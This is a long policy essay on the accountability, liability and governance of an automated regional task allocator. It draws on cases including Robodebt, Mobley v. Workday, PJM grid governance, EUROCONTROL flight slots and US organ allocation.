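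Chains of software agents can have the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues use the management term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone follows without thinking. Each agent in a long chain can pass on a request that breaks no rule, even if it makes little sense. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question such requests, as the firm's scheduling agent might have done when it saw a "routine" transfer to an emergency operating theatre. A liability firebreak would settle who pays for the chain's mistakes, but it wouldn't make any agent notice them.

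### The person nearest the failure

The duty manager is the easiest person to blame, because the decision log has her name next to the dismissed warning. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a person with little control can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

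Suppose the duty manager received 60 warnings that evening and 57 were false alarms. She still dismissed a correct one, but the operator had chosen the alarm settings and put only one person on the shift.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how hard it can be to tell an operator who is really at fault from one who is a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's failures. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They did charge the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had neglected a real duty, since investigators found that she had been looking at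 her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The table shows what each party in the transfer case controlled and knew. The last column is a rough guide because the law varies between countries.

| | Control | Knowledge | Duty | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health authority | Set the weights | Doctors had told it that €8 was too low for emergencies | Arrange safe patient transport | Must explain its choice, but damages are unlikely |
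| Vendor | Built and tested the model | Knew the model misread 2% of urgent requests | Supply safe software and disclose its limits | Possible product liability for the injury |
| Operator | Ran the system, set the alarms and staffing | Had a warning on screen for 35 minutes | Run the service with reasonable care | Negligence, probably the patient's strongest claim |
| Transport firm | Reported its own capacity | Knew it had no free vehicle | Report capacity truthfully | Breach of its contract with the operator, perhaps negligence towards the patient |
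| Duty manager | Could reassign the trip, but not change the alarms | Saw the warning among 59 others | Handle warnings with reasonable care | Her employer normally pays, but she may lose her job |

The authority had the most influence over the system but is among the least likely to pay damages, because courts are reluctant to award them for policy choices about public money. The low weight may also have delayed thousands of other patients' transfers by a few minutes each, without causing any injury they could sue over.

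### What a public body can hand over

A public body can usually delegate work, but it keeps its legal duty. If the law requires the health authority to provide patient transport, the authority still has to provide it when the operator fails.

Under administrative law, a body that parliament has entrusted with a decision must generally make that decision itself unless the law allows otherwise. The authority could therefore let an operator send each routine transfer to the firm that scores best under published rules. It would have a much weaker legal case for letting the operator decide what an hour of an emergency patient's time is worth.

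Some countries have specific rules for government decisions made by software. German law allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Australian social security law lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own.

An authority that uses an allocator should at least keep control of the weights and eligibility rules, and the power to overrule a decision or take the work back. It also needs access to the logs, since it can't explain a decision to a patient if only the operator knows the reasons. And it needs staff who understand the weights, or its control over them will be a formality.

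### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the best-documented case of a government automating decisions unlawfully. From 2015, Australia used data matching, and soon an automated online system, to reclaim welfare payments. According to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the system compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain why, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

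Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. If the employer's record covered the whole year, averaging would make her appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including a total of A$13,000 while on benefits. The department would demand money back, although the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned each fortnight.

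Officials had matched the same data for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for a person to check. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. It left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so people would have to reply online. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months.

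Staff at the Department of Human Services devised the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that officials should develop the plan and consider the legal change. Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging. Cabinet approved the scheme.

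The department also had practical warnings. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so it could expect to use averaging on most of the others. It launched the online system nationally in September 2016 anyway. In 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so other people couldn't rely on Carney's. The scheme continued until after a 2019 Federal Court case established that it was unlawful.

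By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InQueensland (2023). It had expected to save A$4.7 billion, but spent A$971 million on the scheme and saved A$406 million. In 2021 a court approved a settlement that ThePrint puts at A$1.8 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts rather than compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

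The consequences for individuals were much lighter. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to make sure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful. He rejected these findings. The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which reported in March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell misled another department that was helping to prepare the Cabinet proposal. In 2017, Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC referred neither for prosecution, because their key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal court.

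The NACC cleared Morrison and the other three of corruption. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The two inquiries' findings on his responsibility may be compatible, since a minister can fail in a duty without being corrupt. But the welfare organisation ACOSS (2026) called the outcome "devastating" for the victims.

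In response to the Robodebt Royal Commission, the Australian government said it would consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of schemes like Robodebt.

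### How debt collection differs from allocating tasks

The Robodebt calculation had a correct answer because the law specified which income counted. A patient would find it harder to prove that the allocator chose wrongly between a cheap van and a quick one, because there is often no correct choice.

People who received a Robodebt letter also knew that something had happened to them, whereas a patient who waits an extra hour may never learn that another vehicle was closer. The government could refund the money, though it could not undo the distress, while the loss of the man's leg is permanent.

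Robodebt is more relevant to how an authority approves a system. Officials dropped a legal warning between the minister's signature and the Cabinet's decision, and the same could happen to the doctors' warning about the €8 weight. An allocator would also involve parties that Robodebt did not. The Australian government devised the scheme, ran it and received the money, so the victims knew whom to sue.

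### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether the company that supplies the software can be liable, along with the organisation that uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment software company Workday and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. American discrimination law covers an employer's "agent", and he argued that Workday became one when employers let its software screen applicants.

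In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but she let the case continue on claims that its software had put some groups at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. In her view, the software did more than apply employers' criteria mechanically, since it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Workday denies discriminating. It says its customers "maintain full control" of hiring, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

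The main difficulty with Mobley's theory is that a principal normally controls its agent, while employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its results. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can change the software's settings, audit or override its results, or end the contract. Workday has also argued that another part of the case, on age discrimination, relies on a federal agency's interpretation to which courts no longer have to defer. Chang answers that the agent theory comes from the statute's wording and ordinary agency law, so it doesn't depend on the federal agency's interpretation.

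No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to sue together. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period, and just over 15,000 people joined the lawsuit. In September 2026 the applicants asked to bring their other claims as a group too, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

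On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the wider group and break up the existing one. Workday argues that each customer sets up the software differently and that nobody has shown its tools assessed most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Lin has scheduled a hearing on the wider group for March 2027.

Workday's defence is a form of the many-hands problem, because the decisions are spread over thousands of employers. The operator of an allocator would find that defence harder to use, since one set of weights would apply to everyone in the region. But the agent theory might also fit the operator less well. A transport firm can't change the allocator's settings or overrule its choices, so by Chang's test the operator looks less like the firm's agent. The operator may instead be the health authority's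 agent, but the authority doesn't employ the drivers.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The man who lost his leg might have a claim against the vendor under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, even when customers only reach it over the internet.

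He would have to prove that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the vendor was careless. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he may only need to show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

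The vendor could reply that it had disclosed the 2% error rate and that no language model reads every message correctly. The court would have to decide how much safety people can expect from software that handles emergency transfers. The €8 weight probably wouldn't count as a defect in the vendor's product, because the health authority chose it.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It excludes several losses that an allocator is likely to cause:

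- Lost income on its own, such as a driver's earnings during a wrongful suspension. Earnings lost because of an injury are different, and an injured person can claim them.
- Discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they cause one of the covered kinds of damage.
- Damage to property used only for work, such as a transport firm's van, and to data used for professional purposes.
- Any loss to a company, because only individuals can claim.

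The care agency that lost its visits and the driver with the broken heater would therefore get nothing unless they had a claim in contract or under other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Four proposed remedies

A region could start by naming one senior official who approves the system's weights, receives serious warnings and answers publicly for failures. She might become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures she had little power to prevent, and she may have left by the time anyone discovers the harm. She would therefore need to see every warning and have the power to delay a launch or stop the system. Her organisation would remain liable for damages. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended attaching legal advice to proposals that go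 to Cabinet and allowing disciplinary findings against agency heads who have left.

Strict operator liability would make the operator pay for harm without proof that it was at fault. The man would have one party to sue instead of four, and the operator already has the records it needs to find out what happened. But an allocator has to make some people wait. If two patients need the only free vehicle, an operator that had to pay for every bad outcome would be liable whichever patient it chose, and it might start avoiding difficult cases. Strict liability could instead apply only when the operator breaks a published standard, such as a maximum time for emergency transfers. The operator would still have to accept every eligible patient, and it could recover money from a firm that lied about its capacity.

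Compulsory insurance would make sure there is money to compensate injured people. Suppose one task in 100,000 causes a serious injury, and each injury costs €200,000. The average cost is €2 a task, or about €8.8 million a year for the regional allocator. An insured operator might become careless, but the insurer could discourage this by making the operator pay the first part of each claim and charging it more after a bad audit. A software fault that injures many people at once is harder to insure against. If one fault injured 1,000 people, the claims would total €200 million, or almost 23 years of premiums at €8.8 million a year. The insurer would probably cap its cover, so the government would have to decide beforehand whether to pay the rest.

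Companies can divide the cost afterwards through contractual indemnities, in which one company promises to cover another's losses. Suppose the operator pays the man €600,000, and an arbitrator puts 50% of the fault on the operator, 30% on the transport firm and 20% on the vendor. The firm owes €180,000 but has only €100,000. The vendor owes €120,000, but its contract caps its liability at €50,000. The operator therefore bears €450,000 instead of €300,000.

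A powerful operator could also use indemnities to shift the cost of its own mistakes onto small firms that can't realistically refuse its terms. A regulator could limit each indemnity to matters that the firm controls, such as the capacity it reports, and require firms to carry insurance for that amount to be eligible. The firms would pass some of the cost on in their prices, but the man would still get his full €600,000 from the operator, whatever the companies had agreed.

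## Who owns, runs and supervises the allocator

The health authority had kept the €8 weight against doctors' advice, and that weight helped delay the man who lost his leg. Compensation would help him, but it wouldn't change the weight. An allocator needs people to do five jobs: write the allocation rules, operate the system, monitor it, hear appeals, and order changes when the others fail to act. A region can give all five jobs to one body or split them up.

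### Combinations that create conflicts of interest

An operator that also writes the rules can choose ones that raise its income. If it earns a fee for every completed task, it gains from weights that favour short, easy tasks. An operator that monitors itself decides which of its failures to count. When the body that chose a weight also hears complaints about it, it has to admit its own mistake to uphold a complaint.

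A supervisor that orders a change and then measures the results has a milder conflict of interest. It would like the change to succeed, but outsiders can check its conclusion if it publishes the data. The same body can monitor and hear appeals fairly well, because complaints help it decide what to investigate, but an operator may not trust an appeal panel that recently criticised it in a monitoring report.

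Separating the jobs of rule-maker, operator and monitor achieves little if the people who do them own shares in a transport firm. Kakao's critics objected to an operator having its own taxi franchise, and a rule-maker or monitor with one would have much the same stake in who gets work.

### Grid operators in the United States

A regional grid operator owns none of the power stations it directs, and it tries to meet demand as cheaply as the power lines allow. Suppose demand is 200 megawatts and three stations can supply 100 each. Station A offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour, B at $30 and C at $60. The operator runs A and B and pays both $30, the price of the most expensive power it needs. If demand rises to 201 megawatts, it also needs C, and all three stations get $60.

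An operator that owned A could therefore earn an extra $3,000 an hour by adding one megawatt to its forecast. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) addressed this incentive in Order No. 2000 of 1999, which bars regional operators and their staff from having a financial interest in companies that use the market.

Generators can also be tempted to overcharge, since C could ask $600 when nobody else can supply the last megawatt. PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, tests for this and caps a station's offer at its costs where too few competitors could replace it. An outside company, Monitoring Analytics, watches PJM's market and reports suspected violations to FERC, but it can't change the rules or fine anyone. The monitoring team used to be part of PJM. In 2007 its head, Joseph Bowring, told FERC that PJM's managers had interfered with his reports, and the next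 year the team became a separate company.

PJM's rules come from a less independent process. Its members, which include generators, utilities and large electricity users, vote in five equally weighted sectors. Willis explains in *Josh Shapiro Wants Politicians’ Hands on the Grid*, a post on a partisan blog, that major proposals need two-thirds of the sector-weighted vote. Any two united sectors can therefore block a major change, because the other three hold only 60% of the vote. Four sectors can pass a rule that every member of the fifth opposes, even if that sector represents electricity users.

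PJM's board makes the final decision on many changes, but the members elect the board. PJM (2026) describes a nominating committee with one representative from each of the five sectors and three board members, one of whom has no vote, so the sectors hold five of the seven votes. The whole membership then votes on the committee's candidates. In May 2025 the members refused to re-elect two board members, including the chair. A White House official later said the board had to be able to act "without fear of being fired after every board meeting", according to The Daily Record's *Transparency and independence of PJM in focus as FERC mulls major reforms* (2026).

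He was speaking at a FERC conference in July 2026, after a jump in power prices had raised some utilities' rates by 20% or more, as Utility Dive reported. PJM (2026) had told FERC that its process works well in many cases but can stall on significant matters. Campaign groups complained in a joint letter published by LCV (2026) that companies with a direct financial interest in PJM's decisions have disproportionate voting power. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, spoke of a "grave legitimacy crisis" and gave the members until the end of September to agree on reforms.

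Several plans followed. In PJM's *FERC Mediation Term Sheet* (2026), managers proposed that board members could not be renominated after nine years, and said they would explore open sessions on major decisions. According to Willis, they also wanted to make the members' votes advisory. ODEC (2026), a member cooperative, suggested public voting records and seats for the states on the nominating committee. It also proposed to stop affiliated companies from voting separately in the lower committees, where a group with ten member subsidiaries can cast ten votes.

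On 30 September the members voted on three plans, from PJM, from consumer advocates and from a group of members. Altenburg (2026), in *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM*, recounts that they approved only the group's plan, which the states called unsatisfactory. Willis, who openly sides with the companies, reports that the members adopted the plan's legal text on 18 November. The companies whose voting power was in dispute thus used that power to reject a plan that would have reduced it. FERC may still overrule them. Peskoe (2026), in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance*, argues that FERC can change both the nominating committee and the division of rights to file new rules.

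A region could copy the ban on financial interests, the outside monitor and the regulator with power to intervene. It shouldn't let suppliers control who sits on the board. The cap on offers is harder to copy because a monitor can estimate a gas-fired station's costs from the price of gas, but has no similar benchmark for how long a frail patient's care visit should take.

### Flight slots in Europe

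On a stormy day, a stretch of European airspace that normally takes 40 flights an hour may take only 20. EUROCONTROL, an organisation with more than 40 member states, then gives each flight a take-off slot. The slot applies to one flight on one day, unlike the airport slots that airlines hold for a whole season. EUROCONTROL does this as Network Manager, a role the European Commission has assigned to it until the end of 2029.

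Controllers responsible for the airspace say how many flights they can handle. The Network Manager's software puts the flights in the order they would have reached that airspace, then works back to a take-off time for each. A flight may take off from five minutes before that time to ten minutes after it. Emergency medical flights don't have to queue.

Airlines can then exchange slots. Suppose an airline planned one flight for 10:00 and another for 10:10, and the flights get slots at 10:20 and 10:50. The second carries 60 passengers with a tight connection. If the airline swaps the slots, the second flight leaves ten minutes late instead of 40, and the first leaves 50 minutes late instead of 20. The total delay is still an hour, and no other airline is affected. The Network Manager doesn't need to know about the connections. Hayek thought a central planner would lack this kind of local knowledge.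 Two airlines can also swap with each other if both agree and the Network Manager finds the exchange workable.

EU law defines the Network Manager's job, mainly in Commission Implementing Regulation 2019/123. Airlines, airports, air traffic control providers and the military are represented on its management board, and the EU's aviation safety agency oversees safety. EUROCONTROL, which holds the role, is not an airline, so it gains nothing by letting one airline go first. It does run its own control centre at Maastricht, which is a possible conflict of interest, but a fixed queue gives it little room to favour anyone.

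Hospitals could swap in the same way. If a ward had two patients waiting for rides at different times, it could give the earlier van to the one in pain. But an airline bears much of the cost of its own swaps, while a ward would be deciding for its patients, so no swap should push a patient past a medical deadline. The queue itself would transfer less well, because it decides only the time a flight leaves, while an allocator also has to choose which firm does the work. A strict queue with no exception for emergencies would also have been worse for the man with the blocked artery than an allocator that gave delay a low weight.

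### Organ allocation in the United States

The United States splits organ allocation among several bodies. The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national policy. UNOS, a non-profit, runs the matching system. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, supervises both and can order changes on behalf of the health secretary. The OPTN board became legally independent of UNOS's board only in August 2024, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *HRSA Modernizes Nation’s Organ Transplant System, Ends Current Contract Monopoly*. A national election then produced a new 34-member board, as Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reforms organ procurement* reports.

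The matching system ranks the patients for each organ, and one of 55 regional procurement organisations must offer the organ to them in that order. In 2024 these organisations skipped patients for 19% of transplants from deceased donors, about six times as often as a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. A government dashboard later showed that 15.2% of allocations were out of order in June 2025, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

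HRSA (2025) said that the law lets only transplant centres, not procurement staff, skip patients to save an organ that would otherwise go to waste, and only for a particular organ. It also said that staff were offering organs by phone call and text message, which nobody could audit, and that OPTN policy did not define an "offer". Members of OPTN's own standards committee worried about organs that went out of order to a local centre with business ties to the head of a procurement organisation. If hospitals and firms bypassed the regional allocator for 19% of its tasks, they would arrange 2,280 tasks a day among themselves, and nobody could check those against the rules.

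#### The lung weight

The score that ranks patients for donor lungs is a published weighted formula, much like an allocator's. Until 2026, ten of its 100 points rewarded a short distance between donor and patient. The other 90 covered factors such as urgency, expected survival and how hard a patient is to match. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the new weights, with 15 points for distance and the other weights reduced in proportion. The change was meant to simplify logistics and reduce departures from the official order.

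Suppose patient X has 62 of the 90 other points and lives far from the donor, earning two points out of ten for distance. Patient Y has 54 and lives close by, earning nine. X used to win by 64 to 63. Distance is now worth 15 points instead of 10, which raises its weight relative to everything else by 59% (from 10/90 to 15/85). Leaving aside a change in how the formula converts miles to points, X now has 62 × 85/90 + 3 = 61.6 and Y has 54 × 85/90 + 13.5 = 64.5, so Y gets the lungs.

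OPTN (2025) summarises the 20 November 2025 meeting at which its board made this decision. The lung committee met the same day and had little time for modelling, but the modelling it did linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list. All its members were uneasy about changing the score while departures from the official order were already falling. If the board insisted on a change, nine members favoured 15% as the most responsible option, and three abstained. The board approved the change by 30 votes to 2 as an emergency action, which allowed public comment to begin up to six months after the change took effect. The new weight expires after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

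The change took effect on 7 May 2026, according to transplant directors who commented on it. The 168 days between the vote and that date were ample time for an ordinary consultation. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) had asked, in a letter backed by 17 patient groups, when the change would happen and whether the public could comment first.

The new weight may still be right. The transplant directors, from California and Washington, said it would reduce their patients' access to lungs. RT Magazine describes a study of 3,917 candidates that found fewer donors effectively available in the West than in parts of the Midwest and South. But one commenter who works for a member institution changed his mind and partly supported the reform, arguing that it could weaken the incentive to wait until patients are extremely ill before listing them. In June a board member was still asking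 for a dashboard that showed each organ separately, according to OPTN (2026). HRSA isn't neutral either, because its own analysis prompted the change.

#### Splitting up the contractor's work

UNOS ran the system that matched organs to patients and also helped check how people used it. Each month, it helped a committee review whether organs had gone to patients in the right order, according to HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*. HRSA has since assigned compliance, safety and policy support to other contractors, and collects the transplant network's fees itself.

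The handover left gaps. UNOS's work on safety, compliance and policy ended on 29 December 2025, but a new contractor did not take over safety and compliance until 29 May 2026, and HRSA did not award the policy work until 27 July (HRSA, 2026). UNOS, which had reason to complain because it had lost the work, said the agency had refused to put transition terms in its contract. HRSA said in *A Year in Review* (2026) that it had expanded its own management of critical safety functions. A region that separates an operator from its monitor should still hire the new monitor before the old one leaves.

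The published score, the independent board and the expiry date would suit an allocator. The patients' ability to organise would be harder to reproduce. People waiting for lungs know they are waiting, often for months, and foundations write letters for them. The people who will need a ride home from hospital next March don't know it yet, so no group will object on their behalf when someone changes the delay weight.

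### Five forms of ownership

The table compares five ways to organise the operator. The ratings are judgements, and a good contract or a weak regulator could change several of them.

| | Conflict of interest | Expertise | Exit | Speed | Cost | Political accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | No profit motive, but may hide failures that embarrass ministers | Hard to recruit at public pay | Poor, especially if the law requires its use | Slow to change rules | No profit to pay, weak pressure to save | Strong, through elected ministers |
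| Independent non-profit operator | Low if staff and board have no stake in suppliers | Good | Poor for firms, but the region can replace it | Moderate | Fees can creep up | Indirect, through its contract and regulator |
| Member-owned body | High, because members vote on their own income | Best on practical details | Poor for small members | Slow when members disagree | Members watch the fees | Weak |
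| Regulated private company | High if it gains from particular matches | Good, and well paid | Poor without a real competitor | Fast | Includes profit and a strong regulator | Indirect |
| Several interoperable allocators | Lower for each, though they may court big customers | Spread thinly | Best | Fast alone, slow to change shared standards | Several staffs and systems | Blurred |

PJM shows that the first column depends on control as well as legal form. Its staff are financially independent of the generators, but its members vote on the rules and the board, so in practice it falls between a non-profit operator and a member-owned body.

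Regulation doesn't always remove a private owner's conflict of interest. National Grid used to run Great Britain's electricity system while also owning power lines, so it had a stake in advice about building more of them. The government bought the system operator in 2024 and made it a public body.

Non-profit status alone doesn't keep costs down. The American transplant network raised its registration fee by 22% in October 2026, to $1,268 per patient, after its board voted 26 to 1 for the increase, according to HRSA (2026). A tender puts some pressure on an organisation with no competitor in its area. American regulators are trying this with organ procurement. A rule finalised in November 2026 should open 35 service areas to competition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026).

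Having several allocators would give firms alternatives, and might worsen the matching less than people expect. In the three-task example, suppose one allocator handles tasks 1 and 3, another handles task 2, and each can use one of C's two slots. The best total rises from 540 to 545, less than 1%. Preventing the allocators from booking the same van twice is harder, and would require a shared reservation system that somebody would also have to govern.

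### Who would do what in the regional allocator

An independent non-profit operator suits the region best. It can hire specialists and has no stake in any supplier. Its political accountability is weak, but the region can make up for this by keeping elected officials in charge of the rules.

| Job | Who does it | Who appoints them | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Regional government, after a council votes | Voters | Must publish its reasons if it departs from the vote |
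| Operate the system | Non-profit company | Regional government, by tender every seven years | No vote on the rules |
| Monitor it | Resident monitor with live data | Public supervisor | Reports faults but can't change weights |
| Hear appeals | Independent panel | National ombudsman | Can reverse decisions but not weights |
| Order changes | Public supervisor | National government | Can set only temporary weights |

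If the monitor, the panel, the supervisor and the council's office together need 40 staff at €100,000 each, they cost €4 million a year, or about 91 cents a task.

The council has 18 votes. Participating organisations have six, two for each of the three sector networks, and firms with the same owner count as one voter. Workers, including self-employed ones, elect six members. Service users have the other six, three chosen by patients' and carers' groups and three drawn by lot from people who recently used the system, because those groups may not speak for everyone. A proposal needs 12 votes, so no group can pass or block one alone. In PJM, two sectors together can block a proposal. Members serve one six-year term, so they don't have to worry about re-election.

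#### Changing the delay weight

Only the regional government can permanently change the value of an hour's delay. Any three council members, the monitor or the supervisor can propose a change. The operator can suggest one to them.

1. On day 0, the monitor publishes the proposal and reruns last month's tasks with the new weight, showing which firms, districts and kinds of patient would gain or lose.
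2. Anyone can comment until day 30.
3. The council votes by day 45. If it doesn't, the proposal goes ahead without its advice.
4. The regional government decides by day 60.
5. Half the change takes effect on day 90 and the rest on day 150.

One example is a rise from €8 to €11. In the three-task example, A kept one of its two tasks at €9.50 and lost both at €11. Supplier A needed 20 weeks to replace its income and had savings for four. If all its work followed the same pattern, it would have almost 13 weeks' warning before losing half of it, and its savings would then last about eight weeks instead of four, so it would just survive. But this protection would make some patients wait two months longer for the full benefit.

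That is too slow during a flood, or when doctors report that emergency patients are arriving late. In such cases the supervisor can immediately change the weight for one kind of task, within limits the regional government has set in advance. The supervisor has to tell every participant and publish the reason the same day. The change has to start within 48 hours, because anything less urgent can wait for comments. The monitor reports on the effects after two weeks. The old weight returns after four weeks unless the regional government votes publicly to extend the change, which it can do only once, for another four weeks. The supervisor can't use the power again for the same reason within a year.

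With this power, the supervisor could have raised the €8 weight for emergency transfers on the day the doctors complained.

### The case for a single public agency

The biggest problem with this design is that it lets each body blame another. If patients wait too long, the operator can blame the weight, the regional government can blame the council's advice, and the council can blame the monitor's figures. A minister who ran the whole service through one agency could not shift the blame so easily. She could also change a bad weight in a week instead of three to five months, and would not need to coordinate five bodies during an outage.

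PJM's troubles support this objection. It has an independent operator, an outside monitor and a federal regulator, yet its members could vote down a reform that its managers wanted. The public may not even know whom to blame, since voters may never have heard of a delay weight. People facing power cuts or higher bills have likewise "never heard of PJM" and blame the states instead, according to a speaker quoted in an S&P Global report on the states' role.

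The deadlines partly address this, since the council can't delay a decision by failing to vote and the regional government has to make the final choice itself, but they don't make that choice visible to voters. All the other bodies also depend on the operator's data, and after a few years only its engineers may understand the system well. The monitor can counter this only by running its own copy of the allocator, which would add to the cost.

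A minister can correct a mistake quickly only if somebody tells her about it, and when a single agency writes the rules and runs the system, its staff have good reasons not to. Australia's government ran Robodebt itself, and its officials left a legal warning out of the Cabinet proposal. A small region with a trusted transport service might still reasonably choose a single agency, provided that the monitor and the appeal panel stay outside it.
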